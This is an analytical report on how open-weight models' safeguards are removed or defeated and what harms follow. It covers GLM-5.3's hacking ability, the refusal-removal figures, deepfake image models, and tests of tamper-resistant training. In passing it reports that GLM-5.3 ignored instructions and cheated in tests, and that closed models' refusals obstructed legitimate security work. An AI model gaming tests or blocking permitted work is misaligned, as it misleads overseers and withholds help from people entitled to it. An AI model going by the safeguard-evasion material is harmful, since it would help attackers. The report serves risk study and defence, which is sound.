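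A bigger problem is that picking the correct answer from four is much easier than guiding someone through a long task. A person trying to make a weapon has to get materials, do things in the right order and work out why a step has failed. A model could answer the questions well and still be little help with any of this. The safety gap is good evidence that refusals hide knowledge, and hide more of it in larger models, but it is weak evidence of how many people could use that knowledge to cause harm.

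### The case of GLM-5.3

Hacking is easier to test directly because an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, either works or doesn't. This is one reason GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, is the most closely studied open-weight model of 2026.

Z.AI announced the model on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. It became so good at this that Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, giving access only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

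According to a wire report by Baptista and Chen, Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Critics doubted that these safeguards would hold after release, when users can skip the screening and alter the weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) had reported in July that the previous version, GLM-5.2, seemed to resist jailbreak prompts better than other Chinese open models in its tests. But it warned that users who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

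The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best American models. Anthropic's analysis followed on 29 September and compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. Vonk, who blogs about running AI models on one's own computer, sets out the main results of both:

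| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic: taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| CAISI: ExploitBench | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| CAISI: ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |

In the first row, GLM-5.3 succeeded 12.2% of the time and Mythos Preview 13.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. GLM-5.3 looks much further behind in CAISI's results, partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Anthropic had also announced Mythos Preview five months earlier, so a near tie with it is consistent with GLM-5.3 being about four months behind the best models.

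GLM-5.3 also did well when Anthropic's researchers worked with it. One of them had it work on a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. The researcher was an expert who knew what to ask for and could recognise a promising result, so the session shows how much time the model can save a specialist, but not whether a beginner could do the same.

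Other evaluators have since reached broadly similar conclusions. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in simulations by the security research firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests by Irregular, the model repeatedly ignored its instructions and, according to the headline of Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), cheated. This weakness could cause problems for both attackers and defenders. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

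Open models are six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That estimate uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several tests, and GLM-5.3 is the top open model on it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Whichever estimate is right, defenders have less than a year between the first closed model with a given hacking ability and an open one that anybody can alter.

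### How much removing GLM-5.3's refusals added

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), reports that in simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% of the time on GLM-5.3 as Z.AI released it and 100% of the time on a copy whose refusals Anthropic had removed. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

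So a persistent attacker could often get help from GLM-5.3 without altering it. Altering it made more difference for people who asked directly. Vonk reports that the original refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered copy refused between 2% and 12%. Removing refusals therefore mostly saved attackers the trouble of disguising what they wanted. It would help them more with a model whose refusals were harder to get around through prompting.

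By Vonk's account, Anthropic's attempt to remove GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. The widely repeated figure of about $1,200 is an estimate from a footnote, based on a team with experience of the work needing about 600 hours. Both sums are small for a criminal group or a company, and altered versions were online within days of the release.

Running the model is a more serious obstacle, because its weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware. Even the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion weights, which would take about 160 GB at four bits each. A no-code tool on a gaming computer can't alter or run either model.

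Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and it ends its analysis by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute found much the same as Anthropic about GLM-5.3's skill at hacking. Anthropic's commercial interest is more reason for caution about its statement that Z.AI released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Z.AI spent two weeks on safeguards, and the model refused most direct requests for harm. Anthropic's results support the narrower criticism that the safeguards were weak against anyone who tried to get past them.

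### What defenders gain

Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help people who secure computer systems. Finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting and fixing it. Trusted defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.AI presented its release as a challenge to such restricted access. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to the customers of a few companies.

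An incident at Hugging Face supports this argument. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, says that OpenAI accidentally carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face. Closed models failed to help Hugging Face respond, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2. The letter's author had a similar experience when Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to run a security scan on software called OpenWorker. *when guardrails go wrong*, from the same publisher, concludes that open models make cyber defence easier and accuses the makers of closed models of lobbying against their competitors.

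These examples show refusals obstructing legitimate work. They support the case for open models more directly than the case for altered ones, because an open model that already helps with security work doesn't need altering. Defenders benefit from an altered model when unaltered open models also refuse. A company could also give verified security teams a closed model with fewer restrictions, but a small team that needs help during an attack may not have time to apply for access.

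Attackers benefit from open models sooner than defenders do. An attacker can use a working exploit immediately, while a defender who finds the same flaw has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and get users to install it. Open models could therefore help defenders more in the long run and still do more harm for a few months after each release.

### Whether altered models get worse

An altered model would be less dangerous if losing its refusals also made it less capable. Dombrowski and colleagues tested whether it does by asking models 100 harmless trivia questions and having an AI judge rate the answers. Fine-tuned Llama models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, and the larger models lost less. Models altered by abliteration did about as well as the originals.

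The drop in quality after fine-tuning may have little to do with removing refusals. Quality also fell when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless examples, which suggests that training on a small dataset caused much of the drop. Someone with more varied data or less aggressive training settings might avoid some of it.

Vonk reports that removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 did not lower its score on science questions. This fits the Llama findings and Abliteration's claims for its commercial version, but a model can get worse without scoring lower on a knowledge test. The fine-tuned Llama models scored about as well as before on multiple-choice questions even though their written answers had become clearly worse.

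Even a small loss of reliability could matter in long tasks. If a task takes 50 steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61% of its attempts. If alteration reduces its reliability to 97% a step, it will finish only about 22%. A real model can notice and correct some of its mistakes, so the fall would probably be less steep. The same loss would hardly matter to someone writing scam emails, who can throw away the bad ones. Testing altered models on long tasks would therefore be more informative than asking them more trivia or exam questions.

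On present evidence, quality loss is not a reliable safeguard, because it is smallest for large models and for abliteration, the method that takes the least computing power.

### Misuse on record

The best-documented cases of criminals using text models involve closed ones. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites two Anthropic reports on attackers who used Claude, one about "vibe-hacking" and one about the first cyber-espionage campaign run largely by AI. The hacker Uren described, who broke into at least 14 companies, also used Claude. Saxe predicts that models like GLM-5.2 will let criminals run semi-autonomous attacks of this kind in private.

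Anthropic could describe these attacks in detail because they took place on its own service. The same crime committed with an altered model on a private computer would be much less likely to appear in a report, so these cases don't show that criminals prefer closed models.

Much of the evidence about altered text models consists of what people say online. The user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with one may have been lying. Advertisements for malicious chatbots on criminal forums are somewhat better evidence because they show that sellers expect buyers. But they don't show that anyone used the product successfully, and sellers of illegal tools have reason to exaggerate. The demonstrations in Congress showed only what altered models write in response to officials' prompts.

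Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after Z.AI released its weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks. But a month is a short time for an attack to be planned, discovered and investigated, and malicious code doesn't usually show which model wrote it. The lack of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that the harm so far has been small, and even weaker evidence about how much harm there will be over the next year.

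Kapoor and colleagues could establish that open image models had caused clear harm because fake sexual images are themselves evidence that someone used such a model. Advice from a text model, by contrast, may leave nothing behind except a chat history on the attacker's computer.

### What would settle the size of the harm

A controlled trial could measure how much an altered model helps a beginner. Researchers would recruit people with no training in the subject and randomly assign them to use a search engine alone, with an ordinary closed chatbot, or with an altered open model. Everyone would attempt the same task, and experts would mark the results without knowing which tools each person had used.

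For hacking, participants could try to break into isolated computers built for the trial. Some participants should get an unaltered copy of the same open model, to separate the effect of removing its refusals from the effect of having a capable model. Participants should also be free to reword requests that a model refuses, as real attackers do.

Biology is harder to test, because the task would have to be a harmless laboratory procedure that takes similar skills to a dangerous one. An ordinary chatbot would help with the harmless procedure, so comparing it with the altered model couldn't show what its refusals prevent. The people with only a search engine could stand in for someone whose chatbot always refuses. Comparing them with the users of the altered model would give an upper limit on what removing refusals adds for that task, since real chatbots sometimes comply with dangerous requests.

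If 10% of beginners succeeded with a search engine and 20% with an altered model, the trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 in each group, researchers could easily miss this doubling of the success rate and report that the model made no difference. Repeating the trial with small and large models would also show whether the safety gap predicts real help or only exam performance.

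No trial can show how many people would try to cause harm, or whether a model's encouragement would push someone into it. Investigators could help answer the first question by recording which model a suspect used, whether it was altered, whether its answers were correct, and whether the suspect could easily have got them elsewhere. Companies that sell online access to altered models may be able to help with both questions. If they keep usage records, they could publish, without identifying anyone, how often customers ask for help with violence or hacking and how often the models encourage them.

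## Adding harmful abilities by fine-tuning

Removing a model's refusals exposes only the abilities it already has. Adding a new ability requires training, and the difficulty depends on the ability. Thousands of people have trained image models to depict a particular real person, nearly always a woman. But when specialists at OpenAI tried to make one of the company's open models an expert on biological threats and hacking, they made some progress in biology and almost none in hacking.

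### Why a face is easier to teach than a skill

An image model has already learned from many photographs how faces and bodies look. To depict a new person, it needs only the details that distinguish that person's face from others, and a small adapter can hold them. A likeness would need only a very short program by the program-length measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied to text models. A writing style should be easy to teach for the same reason, since a model that already writes fluent English needs only to learn a particular person's habits.

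The trainer can also judge the result at a glance. If the picture doesn't look like the person, the training has failed, and the trainer can change something and try again.

Teaching a model expert knowledge takes much more material. *TheBioCollection* (2026) describes a body of training text, comparable in size to 54 billion tokens of scientific papers, meant to improve language models' general ability in biology. One dangerous skill would take far less, but good examples of it would be scarce, and some of what specialists know has never been written down. Checking the result is even harder, because a wrong step in a laboratory procedure can read just like a right one, and it takes a specialist or an experiment to tell them apart.

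Training on a narrow set of examples also tends to produce a narrow ability. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning two small models on DNA and RNA tasks. Their accuracy on questions like those in the training set kept rising after their accuracy on less familiar questions had peaked. Such a model could do well on a test and still be useless to someone whose experiment went wrong in a way the examples didn't cover.

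Hacking is easier to teach than biology in one respect, because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice system worked. A model can therefore improve by trial and error, as GLM-5.3 did, without an expert marking its answers. But someone has to build the practice systems and pay for a great many attempts.

### Models of real people

Sexual deepfakes, meaning fake sexual images of real people, are the clearest case of easy training increasing harm. A deepfake can hurt the person in it as soon as someone shares it, without anyone having to carry it out like instructions for an attack.

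*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the best count of the models behind such images. It covers every model on one large sharing site that the uploader had labelled as depicting a famous person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Uploaders had labelled 80% of them as adapters. Nearly 2,400 of the models appeared in December 2024.

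The researchers then examined a second sample more closely, reading the models' names and descriptions themselves. The sample contained 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models from two hosts, excluding copies and rarely used models. About one in seven was meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. Among the 100 most-downloaded models on the first site, 97 depicted women and one depicted a man. Most of the women were actors or musicians, but one model depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

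The study is strong evidence that models of real women were plentiful and popular, but weaker evidence about how many of them people used for sexual images. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any pictures, so they relied on what uploaders wrote. About 15% of the models on the first site had a suggestive label and well under 1% had an explicit one. These labels probably understate the sexual use, because the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people and uploaders had a reason to be discreet. But some fans presumably wanted ordinary pictures of a favourite singer.

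According to model descriptions and online tutorials, as few as 20 pictures of a person were enough for training, which could take 15 minutes on a home computer with a good graphics card. The study doesn't record whether people used menus or typed commands, so it can't separate the effect of no-code tools from the effect of training that needs little time or hardware. Hawkins and colleagues also found a jump in uploads in August 2024, when a company released a better image model that was easy to adapt, so part of the growth came from the underlying models.

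Still, the number of people able to train a model matters more here than it does for removing refusals. One altered text model can serve everybody, but a model of an actress is no use for making pictures of a colleague, so someone has to train a new model for each victim. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded these models, one had uploaded 975, but half had uploaded only one, as one would expect if many people had learned to train them.

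People who can't train a model can pay someone who can. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined public requests for custom work and found 289 for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men. Only 24 of these 320 requests were openly sexual, which may reflect the site's rules as much as what customers wanted.

The site later banned models of real people, after pressure from payment companies. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* welcomed the decision and expected it to remove all of the roughly 35,000 models in the study. By then users had begun saving copies, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another host. The ban probably still made most of the models harder to find, but anyone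 who had kept the training photographs could make a replacement in an afternoon.

### Private victims

Most models published for download depict famous people, because other people want those models. Someone who makes images of a classmate has little reason to publish the model. More recent evidence suggests that private individuals are the main targets, and that making a single image may no longer require training a model.

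*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, AI Forensics, 2026) examined free image tools that people can use in a web browser on Hugging Face. The researchers had an AI model read the source code of popular tools, and only 3% showed any sign of checking their output for explicit images. They also asked nine models that powered prominent image-editing tools to undress a person in a picture, which was AI-generated to limit the harm. Seven did so at the first plain request.

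To find out what people asked for, the researchers set up image-editing tools that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, of which 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests (83%) were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in a picture the user had supplied, and 95% of those people were women. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% (about 50) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all the requests involved someone recognisable.

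Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they didn't advertise their tools for sexual use. It could also be too high for image tools overall, because people whose requests mainstream editors would refuse are more likely to try unknown ones. The tools never worked, so some users may have reworded a request and tried again, and the researchers removed only duplicates. An AI model classified the requests, and people checked a sample. Nobody knows how many of the pictures showed real people. Still, hundreds of attempts in one week on a few unknown tools suggest considerable demand.

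In August, AI Forensics added that it had built a prototype that could automatically find tools on Hugging Face that can produce such images. The prototype tests what a tool can do, so it doesn't rely on uploaders being honest about the tool's purpose.

The main source on images of children is the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) says adapters have shifted production of AI-generated material from technical specialists to "ordinary users". In December 2025, its analysts found 202 specialised models in one forum, some of them trained to reproduce the likeness of known victims. This is direct evidence that offenders train and share models for this purpose.

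The foundation's totals are less informative about training because they cover only what analysts found and don't show which items came from fine-tuned models. Its press release, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), reports 8,029 confirmed realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and better video models probably explain much of that rise. If the total includes those videos, the number of still images fell by about a third.

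Reports from children are consistent with the AI Forensics experiment. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* covers a British service through which children can ask for such images to be taken down. Analysts confirmed more faked or manipulated images reported to the service in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Since 2025, children have been able to say if they think an image is fake, which may have helped analysts spot more of them.

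### OpenAI's attempt to make an expert

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the 2025 study OpenAI carried out before releasing gpt-oss, is probably the most thorough published attempt to add dangerous expertise to an open model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, excellent training software, the means to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such an attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

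The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which reduced its abilities little or not at all. For biology, they then used a mixture of public and in-house data to train it to search the web while it worked. A biosecurity firm helped create some of that data, and a stronger OpenAI model generated more.

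The biology scores rose substantially. On long written questions about how someone might create a biological threat, the model's score rose above OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But the researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to web browsing, so the training may have added little knowledge. The model did much worse at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. The researchers had identified this weakness early and built a dataset to correct it, but the model still scored far below the experts. For one of these tests, biologists with PhDs wrote questions about procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could look up online.

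For cybersecurity, the model was trained on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose so little that the change could have been due to chance. In simulated computer networks, which are closer to a real attack, it never succeeded without hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses that more training on hacking puzzles didn't fix, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

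OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests but did worse on the other three and on every hacking test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran outside tests and found the two about equal in biology. OpenAI calls a dangerous level of ability "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. According to the model card, OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached that level in biology or hacking.

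OpenAI had a commercial interest in this answer, since the study helped it decide to release gpt-oss. However, the researchers gave gpt-oss extra training and compared it with other companies' open models that had received none, which would tend to exaggerate the risk that gpt-oss added. They also acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and their supporting software simple, so a determined group might get further. GLM-5.3 shows that training aimed at hacking can work much better than it did in this study, at least when a company does it on a large scale with a newer model.

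In 2026, the American company Thinking Machines ran a narrower test than OpenAI's before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions gave no help beyond what existing open models already offered. The test shows what happens when someone removes the models' refusals, but the company doesn't describe any attempt to teach them new expertise, so the result can't confirm or contradict OpenAI's main finding.

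OpenAI's comparison with o3 is also out of date. The o3 model was below the High threshold in 2025, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. SecureBio tested early versions of the preceding model, GPT-5.5, in April 2026 and found that they outscored every expert on its tests of biological knowledge, though the results on practical tasks were less conclusive. These models are closed. But if open models catch up in biology as quickly as they have in hacking, people will soon be able to download one with more expertise than OpenAI's specialists managed to train into gpt-oss, and will only need to remove its refusals.

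### What a laboratory's result says about a beginner

If OpenAI's specialists couldn't make gpt-oss dangerous in their study, someone with a gaming computer and menu-driven software presumably couldn't either. That inference is fair for gpt-oss in August 2025, but it doesn't extend to a stronger model or better methods.

The parts of the study that succeeded are even less informative about beginners. OpenAI's team had specialised data, tests with expert scores for comparison, and the software the company uses to train its leading models. According to a footnote in the gpt-oss study, assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. A no-code tool supplies none of this, and a beginner who used one to build examples from documents wouldn't know which documents were correct or which important steps they left out.

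The training method also matters. Beginners usually fine-tune a model by giving it examples to imitate. OpenAI's researchers tried this with a stronger model's successful hacking attempts, and the trained model did not get better at hacking.

So the study gives a rough upper limit for one model and no estimate of what a no-code user could achieve. Such a user could achieve almost nothing, which seems likely for biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction about removing safeguards. According to the report, many users will probably lack the skill or the motive, and highly motivated attackers are the greater concern. These attackers may well have the specialist knowledge that a beginner lacks, but they are also the least likely to need a graphical interface.

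### Which harms easy tools affect most

| Harm | What training has to add | Who can check the result | Effect of easy tools so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people, including children | A likeness or a type of image | Anyone | Large |
| Abusive role-play or imitating someone's writing | A style or a character | Most people | Probably large, but the resulting harm is poorly measured |
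| Hacking | Skill at long technical tasks | A computer, for many tasks | Small |
| Biological weapons | Specialist knowledge and judgement | Specialists, or an experiment | Small |

Easy training has already enabled ordinary people to produce sexual images. Training tools may now become less important, because an image-editing model that can undress someone in a single photograph needs no adapter. Restrictions on training software would then prevent less of this harm, and more would depend on what image models can do when they are released and on who hosts them. The EU's new ban on "nudification" apps does not target training software. Specialised models would still matter for child abuse material, where offenders already collect and trade them.

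Adding hacking ability could quickly become easier. If someone published a large set of practice systems and software to run the training, a coding agent could do much of the remaining work, and an attacker wouldn't need an expert to grade the results. The computing power to train a large model would still be expensive. Small models are cheap to train, but they are likely to suffer more from the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back.

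Computing power is the smallest obstacle to adding harmful biological abilities to a model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that, with access to the relevant data, restoring an ability that developers had filtered out of a specialised biological model cost at most about $80. Most people lack the data and the skill to use it, but one specialist with both could train an adapter and publish it. Beginners could then download the adapter without needing a training tool, although they would still have no way of telling whether its advice was right.

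## Whether a model can be made to resist alteration

Developers can make a model harder to alter, but no method of protecting refusals has yet held up well in independent tests without making the model much worse. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the original training data has worked better, but it covers only some kinds of harm, and a paper from October 2026 disputes how durable it is.

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to a model's weights. How much a developer needs depends on who makes the changes. A no-code user who accepts a program's default settings will probably make one or two attempts with whatever data is easy to find. A specialist can read the paper that describes the defence and try dozens of settings until one works.

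### How TAR works

The best-known form of tamper-resistant training is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In TAR, the developer attacks the model during training and adjusts it until its safeguard survives the attacks.

Tamirisa and colleagues took Llama 3 8B and first gave it an ordinary safeguard, which didn't need to resist tampering. In their main experiments they then repeated the following procedure 750 times:

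1. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous material for 64 steps. Each step is one small adjustment to the weights.
2. It measures how much of the safeguard is left in the attacked copy.
3. It calculates how to change the original weights so that the safeguard would have survived better.
4. It calculates a second change, which keeps the original model good at ordinary tasks.
5. It adds the two changes together, giving each a fixed weight, and applies the result to the original model.

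In symbols, the training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

A loss measures error, so lower is better. Here $a$ is a simulated attack and $a(\theta)$ is the weights after it. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high if the attack has damaged the safeguard, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ means the average over many attacks. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high if the model has become worse at ordinary tasks. The two $\lambda$s set how much each loss counts. For biology they were 4 and 1, so a change that cut the first loss by 0.1 and raised the second by 0.3 would still lower the total, because 4 × 0.1 is more than 0.3. Training can therefore increase resistance while making the model worse at ordinary tasks.

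Doing the third step exactly would require tracing how every original weight affected all 64 steps of the attack, which takes a great deal of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treated the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They calculated the correction that would have helped the attacked copy and applied it to the original.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ also mattered. An earlier method rewarded the model for making large errors on dangerous text after an attack. When the researchers tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's error rise sharply for the first few steps, but the error quickly fell again. Rewarding the model for being as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better, and the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

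### What TAR achieved and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues mainly tested whether TAR could keep a model from regaining hazardous knowledge. They used multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score 25%:

| Subject | Score with no defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks, on average | Ordinary knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
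| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

Four other methods did far worse in biology, where their scores after the same attacks averaged between 61% and 66%. But TAR lowered scores on ordinary subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

The averages also don't show some failures, including four of the 26 biology attacks that brought the score back to 60% or more. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied when the attacker trained an adapter, which is what no-code users with home computers usually do. TAR may therefore be unreliable against a common kind of fine-tuning, although someone who wanted to restore the biology knowledge would still need suitable text to train on.

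TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to an average of 63.9% of requests (61.7% in the paper's text), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Its inventors' own figures suggest that a no-code user with the right examples would usually have succeeded.

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) claimed that TAR could withstand "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning and described attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the published version, they reduced the claim to hundreds of steps, and their attacks ran for 500 by default. They also removed the abstract's description of tamper resistance as "a tractable problem" and wrote only that progress was possible.

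Outside testing probably explains the change. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, late 2024) retested TAR and RepNoise, a method that tries to turn a model's internal activity on harmful text into noise. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found small changes to an attack, even a different random seed, could overturn the original conclusions. The published TAR paper cites the study and acknowledges discussions with five of the study's ten authors.

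### Self-destructing models

TAR is designed to make harmful fine-tuning fail. With a self-destructing model, the fine-tuning succeeds but destroys the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

One such method is SEAM, which Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. SEAM trains the model so that fine-tuning it on harmful answers would move its weights in a direction as close as possible to the opposite of the one for ordinary tasks. Each step towards harmful answers should then make the model less competent in general. Another method, CTRAP, simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to reply to everyday conversation with a fixed error message.

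This could work well against beginners, who may not notice that the model is broken or know how to repair it. But the trap must not go off during harmless fine-tuning, or a clinic that trained the model on its own records would break it too.

### What independent tests found

The inventors of each new defence used to choose their own tests, which made the results hard to compare. According to Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues noticed that inventors often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best methods held for only several hundred when other people tested them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure.

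In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues put 21 models through the same nine kinds of tampering. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. For every model, at least one of these attacks raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with special defences. The version defended with TAR did best of the five, with a highest harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. However, even before tampering it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Some of that loss came from failure to answer in the required format, but most came from wrong answers.

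Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four of the seven made almost no difference to average harmfulness on the two chat models. Two others ruined the Llama models' general knowledge, but the models still gave harmful answers. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The defences were designed for smaller attacks than the ones tested, so the results don't contradict every claim their inventors made, but someone who downloads a model can choose a bigger attack.

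*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) ranked TAR last of 11 models. It measured safety and general ability throughout an attack and multiplied the two, so a model needs both to score well. TAR scored 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for ability. Safety was the share of hazardous biology questions that the model got wrong, so TAR answered about 8% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A model that does so much worse than chance has probably stopped giving usable answers. The ranking is a rough guide, since it relied on only 100 questions per test and put an undefended model first.

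Developers rarely publish tests like these on their own models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Thinking Machines has since reported a narrower test of its Inkling models.

### Why defences wear off

A developer has to choose a defence before releasing a model, but people who download it can then train it for as long as they like. Zloczower and colleagues examined 15 recent defences and concluded that most fail for this reason. Each defence assumes a limited attacker. Some protect the model against small changes in its weights or internal activity, and others, like TAR, against a short simulated attack. Enough training moves the weights beyond the region the developer prepared for, where the defence no longer constrains them.

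The researchers tested this by continuing one harmful fine-tuning run for much longer than usual. They applied six defences, not including TAR, to each of four models and repeated the training at three strengths, making 72 runs. The model became more harmful in every run, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest rise was only 0.02. On Llama 3.1 8B, under the strongest training, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

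Such defences might still be useful if they greatly delayed the removal of safeguards, but in most runs the defended model's harmfulness rose during the first pass through the training examples, at about the same stage as the undefended model's.

One defence, called VAA, was partly successful. It kept harmfulness below 0.07 on a model named Zephyr throughout the training, but it had already lowered Zephyr's score on general tests from 66.4% to 42.5% before the training began. VAA did worse on Qwen3 8B, where harmfulness reached 0.36 before falling to 0.24. That model's general score dropped from 45.5% to 25.5% during the training, so the attacker ended up with a model that was more compliant but much less capable.

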